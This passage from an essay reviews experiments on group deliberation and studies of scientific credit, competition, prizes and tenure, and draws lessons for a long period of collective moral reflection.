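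Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that ten months later participants had moved much of the way back toward their original opinions, and that the remaining change seemed to disappear when compared with the control group. Yet a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points in participants' voting intentions, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely, and more of them thought their political opinions were worth listening to.

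This is strange because becoming more engaged might lead people to vote, but it does not obviously tell them whom to vote for, and their policy views were roughly back where they had started. Fishkin and colleagues checked that the two groups had started out similar and that dropouts had not caused the difference. They found most of the effect among people whose policy views were in the middle of the scale or slightly to the left. Some of these people may have begun to vote in line with opinions they already held, which would make them more consistent without changing their values.

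The return to old opinions also has two possible explanations. Participants may have gone along with the group in Dallas and stopped when they got home. Or they may have been persuaded by good arguments and then forgotten them during ten months of one-sided news and a bitter election campaign. A long reflection would have more time to repeat the arguments, but this would help only if the second explanation is right.

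### Measuring three kinds of distortion

Critics of group discussion mainly worry that members may converge because they dislike disagreeing (homogenisation), move further in the direction they already leaned (polarisation), or adopt the opinions of men, the rich and the well educated (domination).

We can measure each of these by putting opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Let m₁ and s₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group members' opinions before discussion, and let m₂ and s₂ be the mean and standard deviation afterward.

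- Homogenisation is s₁ − s₂.
- Polarisation is m₂ − m₁ if the group started above 0.5, and m₁ − m₂ if it started below.
- Domination is m₂ − m₁ if the advantaged members started above the group's average, and m₁ − m₂ if they started below.

Suppose a group of 20 starts with an average score of 0.6, and its better-educated members average 0.8. If five people lower their scores by 0.1 each, the group's average falls to 0.575. Polarisation and domination are both −0.025, because the group has moved away from the nearer extreme and from its better-educated members.

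The following figures come from 21 deliberative polls, mostly in the United States and Britain, with 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Each group counts as one case for every issue it discussed, which gives 2,601 cases.

| Distortion | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination (by sex, education, income or all three) | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

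If people mostly followed the crowd or deferred to the privileged, all three shares should be well above half. Only the share for homogenisation is, and the effect is small. Participants did change their opinions, with each person's moving by about a fifth of the scale on average. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

This is good evidence against the claim that discussion always distorts opinion, although much of the research on deliberative polls comes from people who run them. It is weaker evidence that nobody dominated. The measure would miss a persuasive plumber who won over a table of lawyers, and it reveals little when advantaged and disadvantaged members start with similar opinions. The polls also don't test the effect of fame, because their participants are strangers to one another. People in a long reflection might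 spend decades listening to the same revered philosopher.

Averages and standard deviations can also hide how people changed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) distinguishes two processes that can produce the same average and spread. Suppose five people start with scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. In one group, everyone moves halfway to the average, so they finish on 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. In another, they finish on 7, 5, 3, 6 and 4. Both groups end with the same average and spread, but in the second the strongest opponent has become the strongest supporter. We would expect the first pattern from conformity, while the second suggests that people reconsidered. Careless answers would also change the order of people's scores, so researchers need a control group to show how much the order changes without any discussion.

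### When like-minded people talk

Other experiments have produced strong polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and climate change. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups. Those from Boulder became more liberal on all three questions, while those from Colorado Springs became more conservative.

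There are two standard explanations. One is that people want the group's approval, so they move towards what it seems to admire and sometimes a little past it. The other is that people hear new arguments, mostly for the side they already favour, which can move them even without social pressure. Suppose six people each know three arguments for a policy and one against, with no overlap between them. Each begins with a margin of two arguments in favour. After an honest exchange, everyone knows 18 arguments for and six against, a margin of 12, so it makes sense for them all to become more confident. But they mistakenly treat these arguments as a fair sample, when they all came from people who already agreed.

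In Nozick's framework and MacAskill's morally exploratory world, people move to communities they like. Free movement would tend to sort people into like-minded communities, as in Boulder and Colorado Springs. The residents of each community might then become more certain of their values simply because of who had moved there.

The most obvious explanation for the different results in Colorado and the deliberative polls is how the discussions were set up. The polls mix people with different views, provide a balanced briefing and trained moderators, and do not ask for a verdict. The Colorado groups were like-minded, had no such briefing or moderators, and tried to reach agreement. Groups that have to agree tend to converge, and members may give in to whichever view seems to be winning.

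An experiment in Turku, Finland, in 2012 isolated one of these differences. The organisers surveyed people about immigration, excluded those with moderate views, and randomly assigned 207 participants to like-minded or mixed groups. All the groups received the same briefing, had a moderator, and talked for about four hours. On a scale from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14, opponents in mixed groups moved from 4.33 to 6.12. Opponents in like-minded groups also became slightly less opposed, contrary to what the Colorado results would suggest. They moved from 5.05 to 5.72, and reached 6.15 three weeks later. Supporters in like-minded groups became a little more supportive, and supporters in mixed groups did not change significantly.

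The Finnish results show that polarisation is not automatic, but they do not show that a briefing and a moderator eliminate it. In the control group, which only filled in the surveys, opponents also became more favourable, by 0.49 points, and supporters became less favourable, by 0.51. Such shifts are common when researchers select people for extreme answers and then ask them again. Compared with the control group, opponents in like-minded groups moved by only about 0.2 points by the end of the day, while supporters in like-minded groups became more extreme by over half a point.

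Participants' knowledge improved by similar amounts in every type of group, with correct answers rising from 43% to 63% on average, mostly on facts in the briefing. But opponents who had learned more did not change their opinions significantly more than those who had not. Earlier deliberative polls that gave some people only the written information also found little or no change of opinion. Discussion evidently changed opinions in a way that reading did not, though the cause could have been either better reasoning or a wish to seem decent. Answers were anonymous, which should have reduced the influence of that wish but might not have removed it.

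More recent experiments have used real money. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, had groups play three rounds of a dictator game, in which players decide how much to keep and how much to give away. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports an experiment of this kind in which 216 people divided money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Groups were either like-minded or mixed, and they decided either by unanimous agreement or by taking the median of their members' proposals. Under both rules, discussion moved both types of group towards a fair division. Selfish people in mixed groups gave up the most, while generous people kept slightly more than before.

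Requiring a verdict therefore doesn't always make like-minded groups more extreme. But the change vanished when the participants went back to deciding alone. The selfish participants seem to have yielded to the group without changing their values. Losing money may also have made their old answer more tempting once nobody was watching. People in a deliberative poll, by contrast, lose no money by saying on a questionnaire that they favour taking in more refugees.

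### Who speaks under which rule

Some people can speak less than others in a discussion even when everyone has an equal right to speak. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether this inequality depends on how a group makes decisions. They randomly assigned students and other local people to groups of five containing zero to five women. Each group had to choose the "most just" rule for redistributing money that its members would later earn. Members did not yet know what the work would be, so they could not be sure which rule would pay them best. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous.

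Women spoke less than men and had less authority in the eyes of the group, but the gap disappeared under majority rule with many women and under unanimity with few women. Karpowitz and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Under majority rule, three people out of five can ignore the other two, so being in the majority gives people the confidence to speak. Under unanimity, the group needs everyone's consent and so has a reason to draw out a lone woman. But unanimity also encourages men when they are outnumbered, and they may then take more than their share of the time, so the rule can put women at a disadvantage in groups where they are the majority.

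These results don't contradict the deliberative polls, in which advantaged and disadvantaged people have spoken for about the same length of time, because those polls involve no group decision. Karpowitz and colleagues studied voice and perceived influence rather than whose preferences won. A woman who says little may still get the result she wanted if a talkative man agrees with her. But if she is the only person who has noticed a problem with the proposal, the group needs her to speak.

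Even in a small group of volunteers with no careers at stake, people bring their social rank with them. Equality as Cohen defines it, where everyone has the same standing under the rules, does not prevent this. He also allows people to vote when they cannot agree, which may affect the discussion before the vote, because a majority that knows it can win has less reason to listen. Requiring unanimity gives the majority a reason to listen, but it also allows one stubborn person to block a change. Over centuries, this would favour whatever arrangement the first generation happened to adopt.

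### Genuine dissent and appointed dissent

Mixed groups work partly because somebody in them disagrees. According to cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning, people are biased when they look for arguments to support themselves but fairly good at judging arguments from others. Someone thinking alone does only the first of these. Two people who disagree can each find weak points that the other missed. If they already agree, they tend to give each other more reasons for the same mistake.

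The best evidence for this comes from puzzles. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. They have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. When the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a version of this task in 1998, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups.

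One member who understands the puzzle can show the others why they are wrong, but nobody can check the answer to a moral question by turning over a card. If a group of five comes to agree that equality matters more than liberty, the member who persuaded the others may have had the best argument or just the most patience. The theory gives us good reason to expect that disagreement will expose factual errors and bad logic in a long reflection. It gives us much less basis for predicting whether a group will choose the right values once those errors are gone.

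If a society runs out of disagreement, appointing a devil's advocate may be a poor substitute for real dissent. The Catholic Church for centuries had an official with this title, who argued against making a candidate a saint. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups thought more originally when they faced a genuine dissenter than when they faced a devil's advocate, even one who happened to believe what they were arguing. In a related experiment, facing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had now heard the other side.

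This supports Christiano's remark that good arguments for a view often come from people who take it seriously. It also limits what status rewards can do. Groups tend to dislike dissenters, even those who improve the group's thinking, which may be a reason to honour them during a long reflection. But if disagreeing becomes a well-known way to gain honour, listeners will have reason to suspect that dissenters are only pretending to disagree. It may be safer to ensure that dissenters lose nothing by speaking, and to keep communities with different views in contact so that real opponents are always available.

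### From a weekend to several centuries

These experiments can show that people who disagree sharply can talk for a few days without moving further apart or deferring to the privileged. That rebuts the claim that human psychology makes fair discussion impossible. But the participants went home after a weekend, so they had no time to form the loyalties that seem to make polarisation worse, and no reputation in the group to defend. People reflecting together for decades would have friends, rivals and a record of what they had said.

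They would also have no outsiders to organise the discussion, because when all of humanity is reflecting on what to value, anyone who could write the briefing would have a stake in the answer. In Dallas, outsiders chose the topics, vetted the briefing and trained the moderators, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them.

Small effects may also matter much more over long periods. The average homogenisation in the 21 deliberative polls was 0.013. A group that starts with a fairly typical standard deviation of 0.245 would therefore lose about 5% of its disagreement, which hardly anyone would notice after a single weekend. If every further discussion removed another 5% of what remained and nothing restored it, half of the disagreement would be gone after 13 discussions and more than 90% after 50. In reality, people drift back to their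 old views, and children and newcomers bring new ones. Nobody has kept a group deliberating for long enough to find out whether disagreement disappears faster than it returns.

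## Competition for credit in science

Scientists, unlike participants in discussion experiments, argue with the same colleagues for decades, and most care a great deal about what those colleagues think. If status rewards improve a search for truth, we should be able to see it in science.

Scientists compete for credit, and under the priority rule the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that this recognition is the only property right scientists have in their discoveries, because once they publish, anyone can use the result. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled for years over who had invented calculus first, and Charles Darwin was distraught when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing the theory Darwin had been working on for twenty years.

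### How credit can divide the work

The philosopher Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that people who want to be famous can find the truth more often than people who care only about the truth. Suppose the evidence gives one theory a 51% chance of being true and its rival 49%. If every scientist sensibly works on the likelier theory, nobody works on the other one, which is almost as likely to be right. Stubborn people sometimes prevent this. In the 1920s and 1930s, a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right, even though geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent.

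Ambition can have the same effect as stubbornness. Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem. Approach A has an 80% chance of working and approach B has a 40% chance, independently of each other and of how many people try each. If all ten choose A, someone succeeds 80% of the time.

Now suppose the researchers want credit, and everyone who worked on a successful approach shares the credit equally. With all ten on A, each can expect 0.8/10 = 0.08 units of credit. Anyone who moved to B alone could expect 0.4, so people will start to move.

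| Researchers on A and B | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B | Who gains by moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.080 | – | Someone on A, who would get 0.400 on B |
| 8 and 2 | 0.100 | 0.200 | Someone on A, who would get 0.133 on B |
| 7 and 3 | 0.114 | 0.133 | Nobody |
| 6 and 4 | 0.133 | 0.100 | Someone on B, who would get 0.114 on A |

The scientists settle with seven on one approach and three on the other. The chance that both approaches fail is only 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, although nobody was trying to help the group. Kitcher showed more generally that, under certain conditions, credit-seekers divide roughly in proportion to each approach's prospects.

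In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) used this kind of argument to explain why science has a priority rule. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of allocating people among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well in some situations. The rule makes most sense when a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to anyone. The example hardly changes under a strict priority rule. If each approach is equally likely to get there first when both succeed, nobody gains by switching approaches under either a seven–three or an eight–two split.

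This argument supports status rewards less than it first appears to, because people who want the group to find the truth also have a reason to split up. The first person to move from A to B raises the group's chance of success by eight percentage points. Kitcher recognised this and called such people altruistically rational. Credit is useful when there are too few of them, or when they can't tell what everyone else is doing.

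The example also assumes that the researchers are in a hurry. If all ten try A, and those who fail then try B, the group again succeeds 88% of the time. This takes longer, but a long reflection has plenty of time. However, it works only if people notice when A has failed. In Kitcher's story, high-minded chemists all use the more promising method on a molecule that only the other method can solve, and they "are still working on the problem". This could easily happen in ethics, where it is hard to tell when an approach has failed, so it would be worth keeping several approaches going even with no deadline.

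Credit also gives researchers little incentive to try long shots when few people are competing. If a third approach had a 5% chance of success, none of the ten would try it, because a person working on it alone could expect only 0.05 units of credit. With 100 researchers, the credit for A and B would be split among so many people that about four would choose the long shot. This is encouraging for a reflection that includes billions of people. But Kitcher found that large communities can do worse when an approach needs many workers to make progress, because one person who switches to it alone achieves nothing. He suggested that laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once might solve this problem.

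### What racing does to quality

The discussion so far has assumed that every reported success is genuine. In *Novelty versus Replicability*, Romero (2017) objects that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the priority rule systematically discourages scientists from checking them. Rewarding whoever is first also encourages haste. Darwin complained that attaching the first describer's name to each species put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

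The best evidence on this comes from structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public database that includes standard measures of each structure's quality, so quality can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion of the paper. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They used facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared promising proteins (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (at the 10th).

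Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on promising proteins. They finished these projects more than two months faster, but the results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse. Hill and Stein found the same pattern when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless researchers choosing fashionable proteins can't fully explain the difference.

Adjusting for size and complexity, which might make promising proteins harder to work on, reduced the quality gap between promising and unpromising proteins by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared less about being first and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Their work was also worse on promising proteins, but by much less. Hill and Stein subtract this smaller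 decline from the other researchers' decline and attribute the remainder, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. On unpromising proteins, where few people were racing, the two kinds of researcher did work of similar quality.

Hill and Stein backed this up with an experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results. Those who read that a rival was probably working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, while those who read that they were probably alone said 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Scientists in other fields gave broadly similar answers. The answers are only about an imaginary project, but they agree with what structural biologists actually did.

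Later researchers closed much of the gap. When Hill and Stein compared the best version of each structure that anyone eventually deposited, the gap was about three-quarters smaller. But improving a structure usually means starting again with a new crystal, and the best version took an average of about four years to appear. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. They decline to say how much competition would be ideal, because competition may also make people work harder and attract better scientists.

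A long reflection could spare the four years, but it would need people who noticed that the first version was poor. The priority rule also creates time pressure where there was none. Nobody had set the biologists a deadline, and the protein structures would have been the same a year later. A long reflection without deadlines would therefore still be hurried if its members gained credit mainly by being first.

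### How much the losers lose

How much people rush should depend on what they lose by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races in which two or more teams had independently finished the same protein structure before any of them published. The losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners'. At that rate, the loser of a two-team race gets about 44% of the combined citations, which is far from winner-take-all.

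Scientists think being beaten to publication is much worse than it is. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected 59% fewer citations if a rival published first. They also put the chance of being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27%, when it was about 3%. If exaggerated fears cause some of the rushing, telling scientists the true figures might reduce it a little.

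Credit also depends on how well known the winner is. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations to the two papers, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46%, less than the laboratory it had beaten. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the way news spreads among scientists can make the priority rule disadvantage some of them. Habermas and Cohen wanted arguments to be judged without regard to rank, but rank seems to affect how work is received even when two teams have found the same protein structure.

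Making second place more valuable can improve the quality of research. Suppose you can spend four weeks on a study and have a 60% chance of being right, or spend eight weeks and have a 90% chance. Each week there is a 10% chance that a rival publishes first. You get full credit if you are right and first.

- If second place earns nothing, the quick study has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9⁴ = 0.39 and the careful one 0.9 × 0.9⁸ = 0.39, so you gain nothing by being careful.
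- If second place earns half credit, the quick study is worth 0.50 and the careful one 0.64.

Rushing is also more attractive because the quick researcher could use the other four weeks for another study and might get credit for wrong results that nobody checks.

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) presents a computer model of this problem. Simulated scientists chose how much data to collect, and later generations tended to copy whoever had been most successful. When the rewards for being first were large, the population evolved towards small, unreliable studies. Rewarding scientists who came second reduced the problem. So did making each study require more effort to set up, because this penalised scientists who ran many poor studies.

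One result was less intuitive. In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin explains that larger rewards for negative results, where a study finds no effect, made research worse. Small studies often miss real effects, so scientists could earn the reward by doing large numbers of them. A reviewer complained that the main results were "a bit inevitable" given the assumptions, which is a fair criticism of using the model as evidence that scientists rush. It is more useful as a guide to how reforms might go wrong. (In a laboratory game, Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, found that real people also gathered less information before guessing when they were competing.)

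Some journals already promise to consider papers whose authors were beaten to publication. Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science* quotes Tiokhin's warning that this is "no panacea". Early structural biologists had stronger protection. Once somebody had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that person to solve its structure. According to Hill and Stein, this custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

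### When a star scientist dies

A scientist who has accumulated a lot of credit can affect what everyone else works on. Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, thought that new scientific truths are accepted because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea. It compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61, with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived.

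After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict. Other scientists published 8.6% more, which made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. The additional papers came mainly from people outside the field, who drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share became highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars kept rivals out by controlling grants and journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. After a star's death, however, fewer newcomers entered the field when the star's close collaborators controlled access to funding or publication.

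The result is worrying for a long reflection because it can happen without anyone abusing their position. If people revere a moral philosopher, others may decide to write about something else. Even the philosopher's death may not open the field to others, since people still defer to Confucius and Aristotle after more than 2,000 years. But the study doesn't show that the newcomers in science were closer to the truth. Their papers were highly cited, which shows that other scientists found them useful or interesting, and the stars' papers were highly cited too.

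### What would deny credit to a wrong moral view?

Scientific credit is flawed, but it has some connection with the truth. Kitcher assumes that any answer his chemists produce is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". A charming chemist with many friends still can't win the prize with the wrong structure, at least not for long.

Kitcher needs a stronger assumption for theories than for methods. In his account of theories, scientists hope posterity will remember them as early champions of the *accepted* theory, and he assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true. He concedes in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible. In chemistry, experiments make this harder over time. If nothing does so in ethics, the accepted theory may be popular without being true.

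People then gain credit by joining the majority, whereas in the earlier example they left a crowded approach because they had to share the credit. Suppose ten people must each champion liberty or equality, and the value with more champions becomes accepted. Its champions share one unit of credit and the others get nothing. If six people champion liberty, each gets 1/6. Someone who gives up equality to join them gets 1/7 instead of nothing, and the next person to switch gets 1/8. Eventually all ten champion liberty, and anyone who leaves gets nothing.

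Ethics does have some tests that could deny credit to a mistaken view. One is evidence, which can refute the factual claims that many moral views rely on, and another is logic. Strevens has argued in later work that science succeeds partly because scientists agree to settle disputes only by empirical evidence, but *Strevens on scientific explanation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that formal proof works reliably too, as mathematics shows. In ethics, philosophers have proved that no theory of how to compare populations of different sizes can satisfy certain short lists of attractive principles, so anyone who claims to have such a theory is wrong, whatever their reputation. But people usually disagree about which principle to give up, and the proofs don't show that.

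Philosophers also test theories against particular cases. If a theory implies that a surgeon should kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, most people count this against the theory. This is the closest thing ethics has to an experiment. But people's reactions, unlike proteins, can change because of the theory they are supposed to test. Someone who has defended the surgeon for twenty years may no longer feel that the killing is wrong.

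If later generations awarded the credit for today's work, scientists would at least find it harder to win credit by flattering their contemporaries. But a view that wins acceptance now will influence what those generations learn as children, so its supporters can help shape the opinions of the people who will judge their work.

Credit need not follow popularity, however. The American philosopher David Lewis argued that every possible world is as real as ours. Hardly any of his colleagues believed him, but many admired his arguments and considered him one of the best philosophers of his time. Admiring an argument while rejecting its conclusion is probably easier when the subject is possible worlds than when it is abortion or the treatment of animals, where people tend to think that someone with the wrong view is a bad person. If Dai is right that people often express moral views to gain status,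 the pressure to agree would be even stronger.

### Credit for errors and new arguments

A long reflection would do best to give credit for contributions that people can assess without knowing which moral view is true. For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has sent a cheque for $2.56 to the first person to find each error in his books, and many recipients have framed the cheque instead of cashing it. A long reflection could similarly honour people for finding a contradiction, a false factual premise or an argument nobody had considered.

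This could restore the useful part of Kitcher's model, in which the pursuit of credit draws people away from popular views. After a thousand people have defended liberty, a newcomer will struggle to find anything new to say for it. An ambitious person would do better to look for arguments for a neglected view, or for mistakes in the popular one.

Tiokhin points out that journals rely on unpaid volunteers who have little incentive to review papers well. None of the reviewers of his own paper checked its code, so he and his colleagues hired someone to do it. He then helped found Red Team Market, a company intended to let scientists earn money and reputation by criticising each other's work at any stage.

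His result about negative findings suggests that people might produce large numbers of trivial objections if every objection earns the same credit. Somebody has to judge which objections matter, which is easy for a contradiction but difficult for a claim that a theory neglects human dignity. Critics would also have more success against precise theories than vague ones, since a vague theory rarely contradicts itself. After a few centuries, the vaguest theories might therefore have the fewest known errors.

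Rewarding novelty creates a different bias. Nobody becomes famous for arguing that it is wrong to torture children, because everyone already agrees, but someone who found an ingenious argument that it was sometimes right might become very well known. Such an argument does no harm if people treat it as a puzzle, but ambitious thinkers may come to believe what they have spent their careers defending.

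One precaution would be to let people compete for recognition by producing arguments and finding errors, but not through the conclusions they reach. Others could judge their work without seeing their names, which would reduce the advantage of famous contributors. Everyone would then report their conclusions privately, as participants in deliberative polls do, so that nobody gained or lost esteem for their answer. This would extend Christiano's decoupling, which covers wealth and power, to status. It would be imperfect, because people can often recognise a famous author's style, and they would still hear only the arguments that somebody had found rewarding to make.

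## What scientists do when they have security

The biologists in Hill and Stein's study hurried because rivals might publish first. Some researchers have much less reason to worry about rivals and short deadlines because they have won a long grant, a permanent job or the highest prize in their field. What they do next gives some idea of whether people in a sheltered reflection would explore, idle or wander.

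The effect of security depends on whether we look at how much scientists produce, how novel their work is, or how good it is. Andrew Wiles, who already had a secure post at Princeton, published little during the seven years he spent on Fermat's Last Theorem, but the result was excellent. Someone who takes up a new subject every year may contribute nothing to any of them. Researchers usually count papers to measure output, look for changes of topic or unusual combinations of ideas to measure novelty, and count citations to measure quality. Citations are the least reliable of these measures, partly because a paper on an unfamiliar topic has fewer readers who might cite it.

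### Permission to fail

Suppose a biologist has two grant periods ahead of her. Her usual methods will produce results worth 1 in each period. A new idea has a 25% chance of producing results worth 3 in each period. If it fails, she gets nothing in the first period and can go back to her usual methods in the second, provided she still has a grant.

| After a failure | Value of usual methods | Expected value of the new idea |
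|---|---|---|
| She keeps her grant | 2 | 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25 |
| She loses her grant | 2 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 |

She should try the new idea only if her funder will forgive a failure. But she also needs a reason to care about the difference between 2.25 and 2. If her salary and reputation are the same whatever she finds, her choice depends on her curiosity and conscience. The economist Gustavo Manso has argued that the best way to motivate innovation is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

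In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for this effect. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds biomedical researchers rather than particular projects. It funded them for five years at a time, was lenient at their first review, and let them change direction. The US government's National Institutes of Health gave shorter grants for projects that researchers had to describe in advance, and was less forgiving of failure. *Incentives and Creativity* compared 73 Hughes investigators with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighted so that the two groups had similar prior records.

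The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison would predict, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. Their research moved into newer topics. We would expect more highly cited and more poorly cited papers from people who were taking bigger risks.

The main doubt about the study is selection. The institute tries to pick people who are about to do something remarkable, and its reviewers may have noticed signs of promise that don't appear in a publication record. The investigators also had generous funding, which may explain some of the difference. They were still under pressure, since the institute could drop them at a later review, so the study is better evidence for long horizons with a serious review at the end than for leaving people alone.

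### After a Fields Medal

The Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, goes to two to four people every four years. Winners must be under 40 or have just turned 40, so they usually have decades of work left and no greater honour to compete for. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 winners with 43 "contenders", mathematicians who had won other major prizes and whose early work was heavily cited.

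Luck has a lot to do with who wins the Fields Medal, which makes the comparison between winners and contenders more reliable. Oded Schramm, for example, was born three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002, and a younger collaborator won in 2006 after building on their joint work. Winners and contenders had also published at the same rate before they turned 40, about 3.4 papers a year.

After the medal, winners published about 24% fewer papers than the comparison would predict. Those papers received fewer citations on average, and winners were 15.6 percentage points less likely in a given year to average enough citations per paper to rank in the top 0.5%. Winners also took on slightly fewer students, so they don't seem to have given up research for teaching.

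They did explore more. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were in fields far from the ones that had made their names. Afterwards this rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for winners. Borjas and Doran estimate how much of the decline in output this explains:

- Mathematicians in both groups published about four papers a year at the time of the award. The medal raised the share in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points, which is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 papers a year.
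- A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to produce, so the extra exploration used up 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of work per year.

That is 12% of a winner's time, or half of the 24% decline. The other half could be due to leisure, or to the committees and public lectures that come with fame.

Borjas and Doran have a good answer to the objection about regression to the mean, the tendency of people who have just done exceptionally well to do less well next time. The contenders had also done exceptionally well, so they should have declined by a similar amount.

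Kollár, a mathematician who served on the 2014 medal committee, raises a more specific problem in *Is There a Curse of the Fields Medal?* Some contenders got into the comparison group by winning the Abel or Wolf prizes. These usually go to people well over 40 and probably take their later work into account, so the group contains too many people who never slowed down. This flaw is real, but it doesn't seem to explain the result. Borjas and Doran found much the same decline when they left out everyone who had won either prize and, as Kollár reports, when they compared the medalists with mathematicians who had given major lectures at the international congress while still eligible for the medal.

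I would put more weight on a different limitation.

Contenders also stopped competing for the medal once they were too old to win it, and nearly all mathematicians this successful have permanent jobs. The study therefore compares people who have already won the highest status in their field with people who could still gain some, rather than people under pressure with people free of it. Kollár suggests that contenders may even do better after 40 because they can stop trying to impress a committee, but their output hardly changed.

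Kollár also notes that Borjas and Doran did not investigate whether the winners' new lines of research succeeded. Results in individual cases were mixed. David Mumford left algebraic geometry and did respected work on computer vision. René Thom developed catastrophe theory. Its mathematics has lasted, but critics thought little of many of its applications, which ranged from prison riots to aggression in dogs. Borjas and Doran also attribute Stephen Smale's work on chaos to the freedom that followed his medal, but Smale found his most famous example, the horseshoe map, in 1960, six years before he won.

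Nobel laureates slowed down less. In *Scientific elite revisited*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2020) traced the careers of 545 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine and found no significant change in how many papers they published after the prize. The average impact of their papers was 11.1% lower in the year after the prize than in the year before, but recovered by the fourth year. Laureates were also more likely to change topic around the prize. A paper from the four years before it and one from the four years after were on the same topic 36.8% of the time, compared with 45.2% around a randomly chosen year. The new topics tended to be less popular.

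This study mainly compares laureates' work before and after the prize, so it cannot show what they would have done without it. Many papers published a year after a prize must have been started before it, so it is doubtful that the prize caused the dip. Li and colleagues don't claim that the change of topic caused it either. Still, the laureates kept working, even though they won at an average age of 59.

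### After tenure

Tenure gives a professor a job that the university can rarely take away. It affects far more people than prizes do, but it is harder to study because universities give it to people who have just done well. Suppose each researcher writes five papers before the tenure decision and five after, and each paper has a 10% chance of becoming a hit. If the university gives tenure to everyone with at least one hit, 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of researchers get it. They average 0.5/0.41 = 1.22 hits before tenure and 0.5 after, a fall of 59%, even though they work as hard and take as many risks as before.

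Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, followed 980 economists and finance scholars from five years before tenure to ten years after. They called a paper a home run if it was among the 10% most cited of its year, and a bomb if among the 10% least cited. In the first two years after tenure, both total papers and home runs fell by 30%. Over the next eight years, papers fell by another 15% and home runs by another 35%. Ten years after tenure, the scholars were publishing about 60% as many papers as in the tenure year but only 46% as many home runs, and bombs had become more common.

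Brogaard and colleagues accept that regression to the mean could explain much of the early fall. It explains the later fall less well, because the papers that won people tenure would mostly have appeared by then. Age alone doesn't explain the pattern well either, since the groups who got tenure after five, six and seven years each peaked around their own tenure year. More committee work might reduce the number of papers, but busy people would presumably drop their weakest projects first, whereas the economists published more bombs. The study has no comparison group of similar economists who stayed untenured, so some doubt remains about how much of the decline is due to security.

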